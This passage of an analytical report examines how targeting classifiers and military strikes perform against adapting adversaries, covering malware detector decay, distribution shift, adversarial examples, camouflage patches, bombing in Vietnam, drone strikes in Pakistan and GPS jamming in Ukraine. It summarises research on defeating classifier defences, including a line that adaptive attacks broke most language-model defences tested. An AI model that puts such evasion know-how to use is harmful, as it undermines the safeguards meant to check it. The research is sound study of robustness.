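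Some detectors decay much more slowly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector of Windows malware that was trained on three months of files and kept an AUC above 0.998 in every later month of a 14-month collection. But a threshold set to give a false positive rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, so it may not reveal that a fixed threshold now flags too many. In a population with a 2% base rate, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% would cut the precision of a classifier with 80% recall from 94% to 72%. The detector was also less reliable on malware families absent from its training data, which grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. It caught between 70% and 96% of the malware in these families, compared with 97% to 99% in known ones.

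### How much retraining recovers

Retraining on recent cases recovers much of the loss, if experts label those cases correctly. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that were never updated with ones that learned from each new batch. The table shows their results beside those of Pendlebury and colleagues. For the middle column, experts labelled only a tenth of the new cases, mostly ones the detector had classified with low confidence. The last two rows of that column show results for the best of several methods of choosing which cases to label.

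| Detector and test data | Never retrained | 10% of new cases labelled | All new cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Android 2015–16 (F₁) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid, Android 2015–16 (F₁) | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, Android 2020–22 (recall at a 1% false positive rate) | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| Random forest, Windows 2017–18 (recall at a 1% false positive rate) | 57% | 86% | 87% |

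The Windows figures probably overstate the natural decay, because Minnei and colleagues combined two data releases whose compilers sampled files differently. Labelling is also slow. *TESSERACT* quotes an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling a tenth of the apps in the first row would take 90 days, and labelling all of them would take 900.

Minnei and colleagues also tried a less laborious method, in which the detector labelled new cases itself and then retrained on the labels it was most confident about. This did worse than no retraining, because the detector was learning from its own mistakes. On the Windows data, recall was 57% without retraining, 52% when the detector labelled a tenth of the new files, and 48% when it labelled 80%. An army does much the same thing when it counts everyone on its list as a confirmed fighter and then refits its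 classifier.

Even expert labels recover less of a classifier's lost performance over longer periods. Kamol and colleagues tested two updating methods on apps from 2018 to 2025, with 400 new labels a month. One reached an F₁ score of 0.71 and the other 0.21. *CITADEL* (2025) presents a newer method that scored 0.94 with 400 labels a month on the older APIGraph collection, but 0.78 on LAMDA. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

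A time-ordered score also depends on how the cases were collected, as the gap between APIGraph and LAMDA illustrates. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared APIGraph with another collection from the same years, 2014 to 2018. Both met the rules for time-ordered tests, yet five detectors all scored consistently higher on APIGraph. At least 15 antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count as malware in APIGraph, compared with four in the other collection, so APIGraph may contain mainly obvious cases. An army could similarly overestimate its classifier's accuracy if it tests only on fighters whom several sources have confirmed.

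Chow and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *TESSERACT*, question the dates *TESSERACT* used to order apps, which are stored in each app's own code and can be changed by an attacker. Chow and colleagues also describe lucky splits, in which a detector does well because of where the researchers divided the years. It is well established that detectors get worse over time, but no single rate of decay applies to all of them, and a rate measured on phone apps cannot be applied to detectors of people or vehicles.

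### Whether causal features last longer

Another remedy, based on invariance theory, is to use only features that cause the outcome, because their relation to it should hold in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, using American census and voting surveys, hospital records and other data. The tasks included predicting income, unemployment, diabetes and death in hospital. Each dataset divided naturally into settings, so they could train a model in some settings and test it in another. For diabetes, the settings were racial groups.

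The researchers sorted the features by reading the research on each subject. In the diabetes task, they counted education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They then trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the original setting and the new one, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the models that used only causes often did little more than predict the most common answer. In the five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting.

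Causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between settings as other models did, except in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model predicted the majority answer. Special algorithms for finding stable features did no better. Nastl and Hardt conclude that people who recommend causal methods should supply real datasets on which the methods succeed.

This result does not contradict the theory, which guarantees only the lowest worst-case error, and only if the mechanism stays fixed and the data include every direct cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the mathematics but doubt that ordinary data meet these assumptions. Their simulations confirmed that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

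Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the 16 tasks, the ones with the largest gaps. Many non-causal features had kept almost the same relation to the outcome in the new setting, so a model gained by using them. They then simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a cause, r stands for the non-causal features, and s controls how these relate to the outcome. They fitted models to data with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test, the model with all features did better, and when s was −1 the causal model did.

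Suppose r is independent of x, and let B be the variance that the non-causal features explain when s = 1. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the model with all features has a squared error of (1 − s)²B, and the causal model has an error of s²B. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, and above that the model with all features does better. At s = 0.8, a mild shift, its error is 0.04B and the causal model's is 0.64B. At s = 0 the errors are B and zero, and at s = −1 they are 4B and B.

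Moving from one American state to another may change s a little, in either direction. An armed group that makes its members look like everyone else pushes s towards zero, and one that passes its phones to civilians can make s negative. None of the 16 tasks had an adversary who chose the shift to defeat the model. For targeting, they are therefore good evidence that discarding non-causal features makes predictions worse in peaceful conditions, but weak evidence about how well those features predict when people try to evade the model. Góis and colleagues studied shifts that people choose, but checked their theorems only on synthetic data.

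Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the choice of causal features. In the income task, place of birth and race were treated as causes, but their relation to income changed a great deal between settings, so either they were wrongly labelled as causes or unrecorded causes were interfering. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to apply to targeting, because the causes of joining an armed group are harder to observe than the causes of income, which have a large literature.

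*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method that can help show which kind of shift has occurred. In one example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was fitted, and 61% in Maryland. The method divides such a drop in accuracy into parts due to three possible causes. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to classify in West Virginia, people who look alike in the data may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia, or Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare in the West Virginia data.

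Cai and colleagues separate these by reweighting both sets of data to resemble a shared population of the kinds of people common in both states. A difference in error on that shared population points to a changed relation between features and outcome, which may call for new labels or different features. A fighter who copies a civilian's habits produces this kind of change, because a record that used to indicate a civilian can now belong to a fighter. The method needs correct labels for a representative sample of the new population, so selective labels would limit its use.

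### Attackers who respond to the defence

In a time-ordered test, the later cases contain only the evasion that people had attempted by then. *EMBER2024* (2025) comes closer to testing an attacker's best effort. It provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detector released with the dataset finds 94% of malware in the ordinary test at a false positive rate of 1%, but a much smaller share of the evasive files. Those files had evaded other products, and nobody had designed them to defeat this detector.

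Researchers on image recognition have gone as far as running adaptive tests, with discouraging results. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker who has the classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and then change the pixels to increase the error until the classifier makes a mistake. From about 2014, researchers proposed many defences, most of which stopped the attacks that existed at the time.

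Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences, all from one leading conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied at least partly on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a step that was random or whose output jumped suddenly. The classifiers could still be made to err, but attackers could no longer find the errors with the usual method. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that got around this and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

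Developers then began to report adaptive tests of their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen newer defences, although most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A good attack takes effort to design and must be tailored to each defence, and developers have little incentive to find one that defeats their own work. A defence may therefore pass its developer's test because the attack was weak. In 2025 researchers found that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the recent language-model defences they tested.

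Some progress has lasted, mainly from training classifiers on attacked images. The usual benchmark contains small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and ordinary classifiers label almost all of them correctly. An attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks to about 74% in 2024, and estimated that more computing power would raise it to at most about 90%. So a classifier that hardly ever errs on ordinary pictures can still be wrong about a quarter of the time under changes too small for most people to see. It may do worse against changes outside that limit, which an adversary in war could also use.

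### Patches, camouflage and their practical limits

An armed group that wants to fool the detector in an opponent's drone would have to change the object itself, in a way that works from many angles and heights, because it cannot edit the drone's pixels. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues found in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) that a patterned patch covering only part of an aircraft could stop a detector from finding it at all in aerial images. They judged such patches a realistic alternative to nets, which are hard to drape over something as large as an aircraft.

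Du and colleagues went further in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022) by making real patches and placing them on or near cars. The patches made a detector much worse at finding the cars from above. Lighting, weather and distance made the attack harder, and they would matter even more for satellite images. Neither study gave the defender a chance to respond. A defender who collected pictures of the patches could train a detector on them, and a human analyst would easily notice a bright pattern on an aircraft.

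RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a great deal about the opponent's system and often has no workable way to deliver the attack. Attackers also often have cheaper and more effective methods that do not depend on the details of any algorithm.

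RAND's conclusion is a useful correction to the laboratory results, in which the attacker usually has a copy of the model and unlimited attempts. Its weakest part is perhaps the claim that attackers need knowledge of the model, since an army that adapts a publicly available detector gives an opponent something close to a copy to practise on. The existence of cheaper methods also does not make a past accuracy figure more reliable, because the detector will still miss a launcher that a commander hides in a barn to avoid the cost of designing a patch.

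## Studies of what military strikes caused

Even if a classifier correctly identifies the villages where insurgents live, an air force that bombs those villages is also assuming that bombing will reduce insurgent activity. Bombing may do so by killing fighters or frightening their supporters, but it may also persuade neighbours to join the insurgents. Researchers cannot learn which effect occurs by testing the classifier.

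Records of past strikes are confounded, as in the earlier example of strongholds, and armies will not choose targets at random. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the enemy's plans determines which of two similar places an army strikes. They have used clouds, wind, near misses and, in Vietnam, a rounding rule.

### A security score in Vietnam

The United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track how secure each rural settlement was. At first, American district advisers used their own judgement to grade hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). After two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match real conditions, the US hired a consulting firm to design a formula. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet,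 and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) used this formula to measure the effects of American bombing.

The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and gave the hamlet a score for each. It started by treating the five grades, A to E, as equally likely. It then used Bayes' rule to update those chances from the answers, using a table of how probable each answer was for a hamlet of each grade. The score was the average of the grades' points, weighted by their chances, with five points for an A, four for a B, and so on down to one for an E. A hamlet with an even chance of being an A or a B scored 4.5. If the chances were 49% for an A and 51% for a B, it scored 4.49.

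The computer next rounded each score to the nearest whole number and combined the 19 results, two or three at a time, until it had a single grade. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. In Dell and Querubin's simplified example with only two scores, a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4. Their average, 4.5, rounds down to 4, which is a B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 gets two 5s and an A.

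The probability tables came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Large changes in the score still corresponded closely to changes in security, so the score was informative as a broad prediction. But the exact cut-offs were arbitrary, and scoring a hundredth of a point above or below one indicated almost nothing about a hamlet.

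Planners considered the grade, along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and other factors, when they allocated bombing missions for the coming week. More than half of air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence. Planners saw only the final grade, and the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin reconstructed those scores from the answers, which survived on tapes subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM, and from probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair.

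### Comparing hamlets on either side of a cut-off

They used a method called regression discontinuity. They calculated how far each hamlet's 19 scores were from the nearest combination that would have changed its grade, and kept the hamlets that were close. They included each hamlet only the first time it came near a cut-off, because bombing might have caused any later appearance. They then fitted one line to the hamlets just below the cut-off and another to those just above it. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off is the effect of getting the lower grade.

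Hamlets just below a cut-off had air or artillery strikes near homes in 4.4 percentage points more of the months between then and the American withdrawal. The average for the sample was 26% of months. Dell and Querubin also combined many reports about insurgents into a single probability that a hamlet was secure, and their estimates imply that this was about 2.8 points lower just below a cut-off. If the grade affected security only through bombing, then

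effect of bombing = gap in security / gap in bombing = −0.028 / 0.044 ≈ −0.64.

The estimate of −0.64 is the effect of going from strikes in no months to strikes in every month. At the average amount of bombing, 0.26 on this scale, the probability of being secure falls by about 17 percentage points (−0.64 × 0.26).

The table gives other effects of average bombing compared with no bombing. The intervals follow from the published standard errors. The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents in South Vietnam.

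| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 | 4 to 26 |
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | 5 to 49 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to 18 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 | 6 to 45 |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
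| All seats on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 | −40 to −1 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

Dell and Querubin found that bombing strengthened the insurgency and pushed villagers away from the government, the opposite of what American strategists had hoped. The strategists had also hoped that bombing would at least drive villagers into the cities, but the study found at most limited migration. The increase in guerrilla squads cannot be explained by insurgents moving in from elsewhere, because the squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself.

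The decline in security after bombing also lowered the hamlet's score in the following quarter, which made further bombing more likely. A hamlet that missed an A by a hundredth of a point could therefore decline until it deserved a B. An auditor who compared grades with later conditions would have found the low grades confirmed, partly because those grades had made bombing more likely.

### Checks and limits

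The calculation requires that hamlets just above and just below a cut-off were alike before they were graded. Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common in hamlets on either side of a cut-off throughout 1964–69. Field staff could hardly have pushed a hamlet over a cut-off, because the probability tables were secret. In a 1969 pilot, the computer produced scores but nobody passed them on to planners, and hamlets just below a cut-off received no extra bombing during that pilot.

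The comparison also requires that the grade affected hamlets only through bombing. Dell and Querubin found no immediate difference across the cut-offs in ground operations, naval attacks or the presence of development teams. Other sources support the advisers' reports of insurgent activity, which advisers might have distorted to justify the bombing or make it look successful. Military records show more American ground operations near heavily bombed hamlets over the rest of the war, which is consistent with troops responding to worse security. In separate surveys, residents of hamlets just below a cut-off reported more Viet Cong terrorism.

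The direction of the effects is much better established than their size. The intervals in the table are wide, and some results lose statistical significance when the models fit curves instead of straight lines. The table also multiplies a 4.4-point difference in bombing by almost six, which assumes that each additional month of strikes does the same harm.

Simple regressions that compared more and less heavily bombed hamlets gave similar estimates. Dell and Querubin suggest that errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Nobody could have known that the simple comparison was roughly right in this case without the rounding rule.

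The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade and would otherwise have spared. Planners would have bombed a hamlet known to contain an important target whatever its grade, so such hamlets do not influence the result. About four fifths of the observations were near the cut-offs between A and B or between B and C, in relatively safe places. Dell and Querubin therefore measured the effect of bombing places on the basis of thin evidence. An army also bombs on thin evidence when it lowers a classifier's threshold to get a longer list of targets.

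The accuracy of the weapons also matters. Half of the bombs from an F-105, a common American bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, and many insurgents lived among civilians. Interviews and memoirs suggest that people joined the Viet Cong because bombs had killed relatives or neighbours. Poverty is a less likely explanation because the economic damage appears to have been weaker than the loss of security and to have come later, though the economic data are poor.

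The same paper also compares two American strategies. The Marines, who commanded one military region, put small units into villages and built schools and clinics there. The Army commanded the next region and relied on heavy firepower. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side had fewer insurgent attacks. The two services also differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts, so the strategies may not explain all of the difference in attacks.

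Results from other wars vary. In a study cited by Dell and Querubin, Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling in Chechnya substantially reduced insurgent attacks from the villages it hit. Lyall argued that the shelling hit villages almost at random, because the soldiers fired at random intervals and were often drunk. Luke Condra and colleagues found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents were associated with more insurgent violence in Afghanistan over the following six weeks to six months, but not in Iraq.

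### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Drones are far more accurate than the bombers used in Vietnam, and their operators can watch a target for days. Most research on their effects concerns American strikes in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region of north-west Pakistan on the Afghan border that then had seven districts, called agencies. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) compared weeks with and without strikes in each agency from January 2007 to September 2011, a total of 1,729 agency-weeks. The study allowed for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected all seven in the same week.

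They argue that the week of a strike depends largely on chance. Clouds can hide a target, the nearest drone may be unarmed or needed in another country, and the officials who must approve a strike may be unavailable. They estimate that one strike reduced the average number of terrorist attacks in an agency that week from 0.88 to 0.68, and the average number of people killed or injured from 2.77 to 1.73. Attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often suspected of working with the government, also fell slightly.

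Johnston and Sarbahi say they cannot show any effect beyond the week of the strike. A militant cell that hid for a few days and then carried out its planned attack would produce the same result. The weekly totals also include attacks from before the strike.

Their natural experiment is also weakened if militants respond to the weather. They cite a captured letter in which Osama bin Laden advised followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. Followers who obeyed would have carried out fewer attacks in clear weather, when drones could also strike more easily, so the study would attribute to the strikes a fall in attacks that the weather caused. Comparing agencies within the same week removes the effect of region-wide weather but not of local cloud. An adversary who knows that drones depend on clear weather can therefore bias the comparison as well as avoid strikes.

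Mahmood and Jetter (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 420 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016 and found that strikes appeared to increase terrorism there. To estimate this effect, they used wind, which can keep drones from operating but has no obvious direct effect on terrorism. Their study covered the whole country and a longer period than Johnston and Sarbahi's, so strikes could have briefly suppressed violence in the agencies they hit but provoked more elsewhere or later. That is the most likely explanation if both designs are sound, but neither study proves it.

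Strikes could increase terrorism by helping militants recruit, among other proposed routes. Johnston and Sarbahi had no data on recruitment. Butt (2019) reviews research by Aqil Shah, who interviewed people in Pakistan and found no evidence that strikes significantly affected recruitment, locally or nationally. Researchers can learn from interviews what people think motivated recruits, but not how many would have joined without the strikes.

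Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the drone programme as a whole by comparing areas where American drones were allowed to fly with areas where they were not. They found that violence fell by more than the damage from strikes could explain. Much of the fall came from the insurgents' efforts to avoid being hit, which made it hard for them to move, communicate or trust one another.

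This finding suggests that evasion can help a campaign succeed even as it makes the targeting system less accurate. A commander who stops using phones lowers the recall of a classifier that relies on phone records, but he also has more trouble organising attacks, at least until he finds a safer way to communicate.

### Killing leaders

Armies also use intelligence to find and kill particular people. Governments may try hardest to kill the leaders of groups that are becoming more dangerous, so comparing those groups with others would be misleading. Several researchers instead compare attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. In both cases someone tried to kill the leader, and whether he died may have depended on something as trivial as when he left a building.

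Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. Campaigns against insurgents were more likely to end quickly after a success than after a failure, and insurgent attacks were more likely to fall. His outcomes include the course of a whole campaign, which a study of weekly attacks cannot measure.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan argues that removing leaders is ineffective because it rarely makes a terrorist group collapse, and that it can be counterproductive against large, old and religious groups. Johnston and Sarbahi object that she selected only cases in which a group had lost a leader. In a hypothetical example, a 20% collapse rate within two years among such groups looks like failure, but if only 10% of similar groups collapse when their leaders survive, losing a leader has doubled the rate. The objection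 weakens her claim that the policy fails in general. However, collapse is only one measure of success, because a group can also survive and become less dangerous, or collapse and leave more violent successors.

A group's age may explain part of the disagreement. Price found in *Targeting Top Terrorists* that losing a leader made terrorist groups more likely to end, but that the effect shrank as groups got older and might eventually disappear. A study of mostly young groups would then be more likely to find that killing leaders works than a study of mostly old ones.

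*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) compares drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed one. Rigterink read accounts of 443 strikes from 2004 to 2015, of which 137 were aimed at a named person described as a leader. A separate Stanford University project, which profiles militant groups without relying on strike reports, listed the target as a leader in only 45 of these. Officials and journalists may exaggerate the importance of people once a drone has killed them, so Rigterink used the 45 for her main results. Fifteen of these strikes killed the leader and 30 missed.

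Rigterink found that hits and misses were similar in most respects she could check, including earlier strikes, the leader's rank and the number of civilian casualties. But hits became more common over time, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of a leader's death with the general trend in violence. She followed 13 groups month by month and measured how a group's attacks changed after a hit compared with a miss, allowing for differences between groups and between months.

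Attacks rose after a strike killed a leader. The increase was statistically significant in the second month (about 48%), the third (about 70%) and the sixth (about 53%). Groups averaged seven attacks a month in the half-year after a strike missed, so this was roughly three to five extra attacks in each of those months. Strikes that missed had no clear effect, and strikes that killed a leader had no detectable effect beyond the seventh month.

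Rigterink favors the explanation that leaders restrain their followers. Experienced leaders know that killing civilians can lose a group its support, and a new leader who is hiding from drones cannot easily give orders or punish disobedience. After a hit, attacks on civilian and private targets increased, as did attacks that no group claimed. There were also signs of more infighting and splintering. However, attacks on military targets and attacks that groups claimed also rose, which fits another explanation, that groups attack to show they are still strong.

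The main result depends on what counts as al-Qaida. Rigterink included attacks by its branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere, on the grounds that leaders in Pakistan tried to control them. Only 44 of the 1,849 attacks she attributed to al-Qaida came from the core organisation or its South Asian branch. When she counted only those 44, the increase after a leader's death disappeared. Six of the 15 deaths were of al-Qaida leaders, so there is good reason to doubt the result if one doubts that a death in Pakistan changes what a branch in Yemen does.

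Johnston and Sarbahi estimated the effect of any strike on attacks in the same agency and week. Rigterink estimated the added effect of killing a leader rather than missing him, on the group's attacks worldwide over several months. Their findings therefore do not directly contradict each other. A strike could prevent an average of 0.2 attacks in an agency that week and still lead to several more elsewhere by the third month.

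The disagreement with Johnston (2012) is more serious because both studies compare successes with failures and reach opposite conclusions about later attacks, but they cover different groups. Rigterink also criticises earlier studies of this kind for lacking data that varied across groups or over time, so they could not fully control for trends in violence. Her data let her control for more, but they include only 15 deaths, all in one region, and cannot show that Johnston's result was wrong for the insurgencies he studied.

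### Switching to other kinds of attack

A policy can reduce one kind of attack while others increase. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, economists who study terrorism, showed in 1993 that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but that there were more attacks of other kinds, including hostage-taking away from airports. The detectors protected aircraft without removing the reasons for taking hostages, so counting only hijackings would have overstated their success.

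The number of attacks can be misleading for the same reason. Rigterink describes a later model by Enders and Sandler in which a group divides its resources between a few large attacks and many small ones. If a strike kills the people needed for large attacks, the group may carry out more small ones, so the total rises even though the group is weaker. Rigterink tested whether this explained her result. After a leader's death, attacks did not kill or injure fewer people on average, were no more likely to fail, and did not shift from military or American targets to easier ones, so the group had probably not just replaced large attacks with small ones.

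Violence can also move from place to place. Johnston and Sarbahi checked areas up to 150 kilometres from the agencies that drones hit and found no increase in attacks and a small decrease nearby. In Vietnam, Dell and Querubin found little effect on villages within 10 kilometres of a bombed one. These checks would not detect a group that sent its fighters to a distant city.

*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, examines how groups in Israel and the Palestinian territories, South-East Asia, Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland responded to defensive technology. It describes four responses: groups changed how they operated, adopted different technology, avoided the defence or attacked it. A group that has used one of these responses successfully may well try it again, so its history can help analysts decide which outcomes to measure besides the one a strike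 is meant to reduce.

### How long a measured effect lasts

Rigterink's figures are averages over fifteen past deaths, and later deaths may have different effects. She points out that the first leader a drone kills had decided how visible to be before drones were a threat. His successor can hide from the start by giving fewer orders, which leaves him with less control to lose when he dies. Consistent with this, she found some evidence that attacks increased more after the death of a group's first leader.

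The effect that Mir and Moore found depends on how much fighters must give up to hide. While drones are new, fighters may avoid phones, roads and meetings altogether, and violence falls. As they learn which of these expose them, they can resume the rest. The same number of strikes could then have less effect on violence. An army that responded with more strikes would be relying on an estimate from a period when its enemy knew less about what exposed it.

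Adaptation can reverse the effect of strikes. Dell and Querubin note that insurgents have responded to more accurate weapons by mixing more closely with civilians. Suppose a typical strike at first kills four fighters and one civilian, and each civilian death brings the group two recruits. The group loses a net two members per strike. If its fighters then move into family homes, and a typical strike kills two of them and three civilians, the group gains a net four members per strike, even if the classifier located the fighters correctly both times.

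## Field records of weapons and image recognition against adapting forces

Guided weapons leave a clearer record of adaptation than strikes on armed groups do, because a drone crew can often see within minutes whether a shell hit its target. One of the best-documented cases is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself to given coordinates. Like a classifier, it depends on incoming data, in this case signals from GPS satellites. An enemy who corrupts those signals can make the shell miss without moving or hiding the target.

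### Excalibur before and after jamming

The US Army ran an operational test of a new version of the Excalibur shell at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in early 2014. In an operational test, a system's intended users try it in conditions meant to resemble combat. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a summary by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that the shell was 97% reliable, above the required 90%, and had a median miss distance of 2 metres, within the required 10. The shell was accurate enough with or without GPS jamming, though the summary does not describe the jammers.

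Ukraine received its first Excalibur shells in March 2022. *The Invisible War*, from The Kyiv Independent, recounts that they suddenly started to miss a year later. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments, based on direct visual observation, in which the share of shells that hit their targets fell from more than 50% in early 2023 to less than 10% several months later. The New York Times saw a confidential Ukrainian report on nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. In that report, the hit rate was 55% in January 2023 and 6% in August, figures that Kyiv Post repeats.

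Neither percentage is directly comparable with the 97%. Reliability normally means the share of shells that work as designed. To hit a target, a working shell must also land close enough to the coordinates, and the coordinates must be right. If 97% of shells worked, 95% of those landed close enough and 60% of the coordinates were right, the hit rate would be 55% even without jamming. Kyiv Post points out that the crews may have had the wrong position or elevation for some targets, and that nobody has published what counted as a hit. Still, wrong coordinates alone would explain the fall to 6% only if crews had become drastically worse at locating targets. Jamming may also have made targets harder to locate, since it affects the drones that find them.

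The published costs suggest a smaller decline than the fall from 55% to 6%, which is about ninefold. A successful strike cost $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, so if the price of a shell stayed the same, the success rate fell about sixfold. The two calculations may be based on different definitions of success.

The evidence for a large decline is much stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of 6%. The Ukrainian assessors warned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many landed unobserved. Suppose, for illustration, that crews fired 50 shells in the last month, watched 30 of them land and saw two hits, an observed rate of 7%. If the 20 unobserved shells hit as often as shells had in January, the true rate was 26%. The small sample adds further uncertainty, because two hits in 30 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to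 22%.

It is also uncertain which part of the shell failed. The assessment attributed the failure to GPS jamming. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, says Russian jammers more likely disrupted the radar fuze, which controls when the shell explodes. The Washington Post reports that guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and that the reason is unclear. Fuze jamming could explain this decline if those shells had similar fuzes.

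### How fast the shell declined

Daniel Patt, a former official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, gave Congress a more dramatic account in March 2024. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), he said that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time after six weeks. He credited the example to Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence research institute.

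The difference between 70% and 55% may reflect the starting date, since Patt refers to first use and the Ukrainian series starts at the end of 2022. His figure of six weeks for the decline is harder to accept. Crews were still hitting more than half of their targets ten months after the first delivery, so the six weeks cannot start at first use. They might start with the arrival of effective jamming in March 2023, or describe only one part of the front. Defense One (2024) quotes Patt in the same month as his testimony saying the decline took "a matter of a few months", which fits the Ukrainian figures. His estimates of how long radios last before the Russians learn to jam them are also inconsistent, at about three months in his written testimony and about three weeks in the Defense One quotation.

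Sources also disagree about whether the shell recovered. In the summer of 2023, a Western official told The Economist that Excalibur was hitting its targets again, but at roughly the same time the Ukrainians recorded a hit rate of 6%. Perhaps a repair had worked in trials or on one front before most crews received it. But according to Ukrainian officials, the United States had stopped supplying the shell by late 2023 because of its failure rate. Gunners had largely given it up already, partly because each shot required slow calculations and programming.

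Once crews stop firing a weapon, nobody finds out whether a repair has worked. This is another case of the selective labels problem, because the last recorded hit rate dates from just before crews gave up on the weapon and is not updated when the jamming changes.

### Weapons that recovered or held up

The Ukrainian assessments and the officials who spoke to The Washington Post also described other weapons. Those in the table all use GPS and inertial navigation, which uses sensors to track the weapon's own movements.

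| Weapon | Record in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Over 50% hits in early 2023, under 10% some months later |
| JDAM guided bomb | Declined within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, improved version in May, lowest hit rate in July, over 60% for much of the year |
| GBU-39 small glide bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hits after its introduction in November 2023 |
| GBU-39 on a ground-launched rocket | Ineffective compared with the version dropped from aircraft |

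A JDAM is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. It can hit within 5 metres of a target with GPS and 30 metres without it, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. Losing the signal should have increased the miss by about 25 metres, but the Ukrainians recorded misses of between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. One reason may be that the 30-metre figure applies only to flights of up to 100 seconds, after the aircraft has given the bomb an accurate starting position. Ukraine's extended-range version can glide for 80 kilometres, which takes longer than 100 seconds because covering that distance in that time would require more than twice the speed of sound.

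Russian jamming may not have caused all of the early misses. Business Insider's *Russian jamming may have hamstrung a US-made bomb kit* describes a leaked Pentagon document from early 2023, when Ukraine had dropped at least nine of the bombs and four appeared to have missed because of jamming. But the director of an American military centre for navigation warfare concluded from the positions of the active jammers that they should not have affected these strikes, and that something else might have kept the bombs from acquiring a GPS signal. The repair fits this explanation, because the Americans made sure that each bomb had a good signal before release. Part of the decline may therefore have come from an ordinary fault in fitting American bombs to Soviet-designed jets. The second decline, after the Russians increased their countermeasures that summer, looks more like adaptation.

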